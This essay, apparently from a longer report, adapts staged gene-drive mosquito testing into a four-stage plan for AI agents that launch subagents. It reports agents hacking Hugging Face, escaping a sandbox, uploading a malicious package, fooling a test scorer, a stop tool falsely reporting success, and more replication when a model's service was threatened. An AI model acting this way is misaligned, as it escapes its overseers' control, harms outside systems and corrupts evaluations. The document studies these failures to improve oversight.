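The World Health Organization published a plan for testing genetically modified mosquitoes in 2014 and revised it in 2021 as the *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes*. The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) adapted the 2014 plan to gene drives in any species and added a preparatory phase, in which researchers, regulators and others decide what will count as success. In one hypothetical example, the drive has to reach more than 95% of the target species and shrink the population by more than 60% within a year of release. Interbreeding with other species in the area also has to stay below 1% over ten generations. Setting these numbers beforehand would make it harder for researchers to explain away a bad result.

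Together, the two documents describe a pathway like this:

| Stage | What researchers must show before moving on | Who decides | What would stop the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The drive works, stays stable over generations and meets the safety limits | A biosafety committee oversees the work, and national regulators decide whether it may leave the laboratory | A missed threshold |
| Confined trial in an outdoor cage or an isolated place | The mosquitoes behave outdoors as they did indoors | National regulators, with the agreement of local communities | Evidence of harm to people's health |
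| Small open release | The drive changes or shrinks the local mosquito population as planned | The same | The same, or a missed threshold |
| Wider release | Fewer people become infected or ill | The same, while an independent board reviews the data | Harm that shows up in the board's review |
| Ordinary use with monitoring | The benefit lasts and no new harm appears | National regulators and health authorities | New harm or a loss of effect, though the response may be to change the programme |

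To end a confined trial, staff can trap the animals or kill them with insecticide. The National Academies advise researchers to check first that the modified animals are not resistant to the insecticide. If the results at any stage are disappointing, researchers can return the drive to the laboratory.

### When a small release does not stay small

A trial of sterile mosquitoes ends when researchers stop releasing them and the last ones die, but a self-sustaining gene drive keeps spreading after releases stop. In the simulations described earlier, releasing ten animals was nearly always enough for a drive to invade a population of 500. Courtier-Orgogozo (2025), in *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive*, cites a model in which a drive released at a low frequency reaches the whole population in about 10 to 15 generations, or a couple of years for many insects.

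WHO therefore changes the pathway for drives that can spread from a few animals. Where the target species lives nearby, an outdoor cage counts as the first stage of field release, because a few escaped mosquitoes could establish the drive. Researchers should ideally get permission for the cage and a small release at the same time. The later stages merge into a series of expanding releases, with no clear line between trial and ordinary use. A trial large enough to measure the effect on malaria may already be the start of regional use.

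The most important decision is then whether to leave the laboratory. WHO recommends an outside risk assessment at that point. It suggests that, to pass, developers should be able to argue convincingly that their mosquitoes are no more dangerous to people than genetically similar wild ones, and that releasing them would damage the ecosystem no more than existing mosquito control does. Tests in indoor cages can provide good evidence about the danger to people but much less about damage to the ecosystem.

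Consent is difficult for the same reason. Courtier-Orgogozo reports that in 2018 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a text that requires the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples and local communities for a release. But a drive can spread to communities that nobody asked. WHO recommends notifying neighbouring countries and reaching a regional agreement before releasing anything that could cross a border by itself.

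### Testing a weaker version first

Researchers could begin with a self-limiting version, which disappears unless they keep releasing it. WHO asks developers to consider this before the first field test of a new kind of self-sustaining drive. Such a trial would show how the modified mosquitoes survive, mate and move in the wild. If something went wrong, the researchers could stop the releases.

A trial of the weaker version may not predict how the stronger one will behave. Self-limiting designs usually reduce their carriers' fitness on purpose, so the mosquitoes in the trial may live and breed differently from those carrying a self-sustaining drive. A version that vanishes within a few generations also gives resistance little time to build up and cannot show how far a lasting drive would spread. Even a daisy chain, which copies itself for a while, responds differently to faults. In Verkuijl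 and colleagues' model, less reliable cutting only delayed a standard drive but lowered the daisy chain's peak. A self-limiting trial can therefore give good reasons to reject a drive but cannot show that the self-sustaining version is safe.

Target Malaria, a research project that hopes to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes in Africa, took this gradual approach in Burkina Faso. It first made a single, very small release of sterile males there, according to Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021). In August 2025, it released a second strain, whose males father mostly sons. Neither strain carried a gene drive. Later that month, Burkina Faso's government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country, even though, by its own account, Target Malaria had approval from national regulators and the agreement of the local community. Activists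 in the country had campaigned against the project.

The second strain was self-limiting, so it would die out without further releases. If the mosquitoes had carried a self-sustaining drive, the same order would have stopped the researchers and perhaps the monitoring, but not the drive. WHO similarly advises against ending a trial without good cause after the first release, because researchers would lose the chance to observe longer-term effects.

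The National Academies stated the conclusion of their 2016 report in the title of its press release, *Gene-Drive Modified Organisms Are Not Ready to Be Released Into Environment* (2016). Nobody had released a gene drive into a wild population when Courtier-Orgogozo reviewed the field in 2025. The outdoor stages are therefore still a plan, with no record of success for agent developers to rely on.

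### Four stages for agents

A counterpart for agents might look like this. The numbers are only examples, and developers would have to set their own before testing began:

| Stage | What the agents may do | Conditions for moving on | What would stop the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No launching | Work alone, without a launch tool | No attempt to start another agent by some other route in 300 varied tasks | One such attempt |
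| 2. Launching in a sealed environment | Launch children that use imitation services | An Overuse Rate below 1% in every setting, and a whole family stopped within 40 seconds in every drill | An action outside the environment, or a child that survives a stop order |
| 3. Capped families with real tools | Use real accounts, with a fixed number of launches and a fixed budget | Three months in which the authority ledger matches the services' own logs | An agent or action missing from the ledger |
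| 4. Open use | Work for any customer, still with caps | None, but monitoring and stop drills continue | Any of the faults above |

A new model would start again at stage 1, and a higher cap would send a family back to stage 2.

The first condition requires 300 tasks because small tests prove little. If an agent passes all of $n$ independent trials, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

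$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

With ten trials, as in each of Zhang and colleagues' settings, $p$ is about 26%, so an agent that never made too many copies in those trials might still do so about a quarter of the time. Bringing $p$ down to 1% takes 299 trials without excessive copying. Varying the settings matters at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4's Overuse Rate rose from 0% to 90% when its service came under threat, and more trials without that threat would not have revealed the change.

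The 40 seconds come from Deochake's heartbeat example. Timing should continue until every service refuses requests from the last descendant, because in Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's stop tool reported success while a process was still running. The drills should include hard cases, such as a child that is offline when the order goes out or one told to ignore errors.

Stage 2 should also test larger and larger families, as Crawley and Tanaka recommend, because a large group may succeed where a few agents fail. A standard like WHO's would also be useful, requiring that a family do no more harm than a single agent given the same job. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents would have failed this standard on the sepsis task, where they caught far fewer cases than single agents did.

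Testers can watch many generations of agents in a day, which they can't do with mosquitoes. But some faults take longer to appear. For example, an agent becomes an orphan only when its owner leaves or forgets about it, which is one reason for stage 3 to last months.

During stage 3, the agents should deal only with organisations that have agreed to take part. In the earlier example, the camera shop's owner never agreed to a visit from an experimental scraper. Limiting the trial to willing partners makes it less realistic, because the open web contains hostile pages and badly protected sites that those partners may not have.

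Stage 3 resembles the release of self-limiting mosquitoes, and a similar objection applies. The behavior of a family capped at 20 agents may not predict what 10,000 would do. Developers can answer this objection by keeping the caps in place during open use and never releasing an uncapped version. Self-limiting mosquitoes need repeated releases, and WHO lists the continuing cost and complexity as a drawback, but giving each job a new allotment of launches costs almost nothing.

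### What developers do now

A national authority approves each step of a mosquito trial, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to move to the next stage. Anthropic and OpenAI used to formally consider self-replication in those decisions, and Air and colleagues described in May 2026 how that changed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for the ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 version made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category in its Preparedness Framework, so it no longer affects whether the company may release a model.

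There is a case for these changes, because a replica does most of its harm through other abilities, such as breaking into computers, and a company can set thresholds for those. But a hacking test does not measure whether an agent leaves working copies behind, or how long an operator would need to stop them. Anthropic also dropped the threshold at an awkward time, in the same year that its Opus 4.6 reached 81% in Palisade's tests.

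On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it internally in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as experimental. It is meant as a first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

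Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

The wait treats internal use as a step that needs its own decision, which is better than considering only customers. But it ends after a fixed time, whereas a stage in a mosquito trial ends when researchers have shown that the next one is acceptably safe. As Lotz describes it, the wait also covers only research on capabilities, so it would not by itself delay other internal uses of an agent. Fourteen days might be long enough to run many of the tests in stages 1 and 2. The wait would be more useful if it could not end until the model had passed them.

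Outside approval is still mostly a proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out the mandatory tests. Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This proposal is the closest to a regulator's decision about a mosquito trial. For now, METR assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices under a voluntary agreement the company made in October 2026.

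### Testing is already exposure

The first objection to staged testing is that agents can affect the outside world even during a laboratory test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and most of them ran on a model that no customer had used. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. Air and colleagues cite another incident in which a Mythos model found and exploited real flaws and escaped its sandbox.

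The rule for outdoor mosquito cages suggests that if a barrier might fail and a few escaped agents could do serious damage, the developer should treat the test as a release and get the approval that a release would need. An agent that can break into servers should therefore not enter stage 2 until the developer has a working stop procedure and people ready to use it. The developer can rehearse that procedure with a weaker model, because much of the stopping depends on the harness and the services that check credentials.

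Even this may be too late if agents already use tools and networks during training. OpenAI's agents first left messages in the shared package service during a training run in May, two months before the attack. In that case, the stages would have to begin with training, at least for models that learn by acting on real or shared systems.

### Do agents behave the same way outside a test?

Unlike a mosquito, an agent may work out that it is in a trial. The July agents had read the paper describing their test and put much of their effort into fooling its scorer. An agent that recognised stage 2 could keep its families of subagents small during that stage and launch many more subagents later.

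Agents may also behave differently in tests than in products without any plan to deceive. OpenAI's later experiments suggested that the July agents would have attacked infrastructure far less often with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products. Another harness could make agents more dangerous in the product than in the test. Developers should therefore test agents with the harness and instructions that customers will use, and repeat the tests whenever they change either.

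This objection weakens some conditions more than others. A low Overuse Rate depends on what the agent chooses to do, so an agent could fake it. A cap on launches and the time needed to cut off a family depend mainly on programs outside the agent, so those results are harder to fake, although an agent might hide a way around the controls until it had a reason to use it. Developers should give these results more weight, and should have people try to break the controls instead of waiting to see whether the agent does.

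### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that hosts its own model can return it to an earlier stage by withdrawing the launch tool or switching the model off. It loses that option once it publishes the weights, because other people can then run the model in a harness with no caps, ledger or monitoring. Publishing the weights is therefore closer to releasing a self-sustaining gene drive than to widening a trial, because people will copy the model even if it never copies itself.

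Public weights also make replication easier. Air and colleagues report that in some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, but the agents had worked out that the model was publicly available there. Removing it from Hugging Face would have closed this route but left the copies people had already downloaded.

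For such a model, good results with capped families provide little assurance, since any user can remove the caps. Before publication, the developer would also need to test what the model can do in an unrestricted harness with its safety training removed, including whether it can replicate. A replication threshold like the ones Anthropic and OpenAI dropped would be most useful here. The developer could also host the model for several months before publishing the weights, and publish them only if no serious fault appeared. This could reveal problems while the developer could still switch the model off, but not problems that appear only after users have changed the model.
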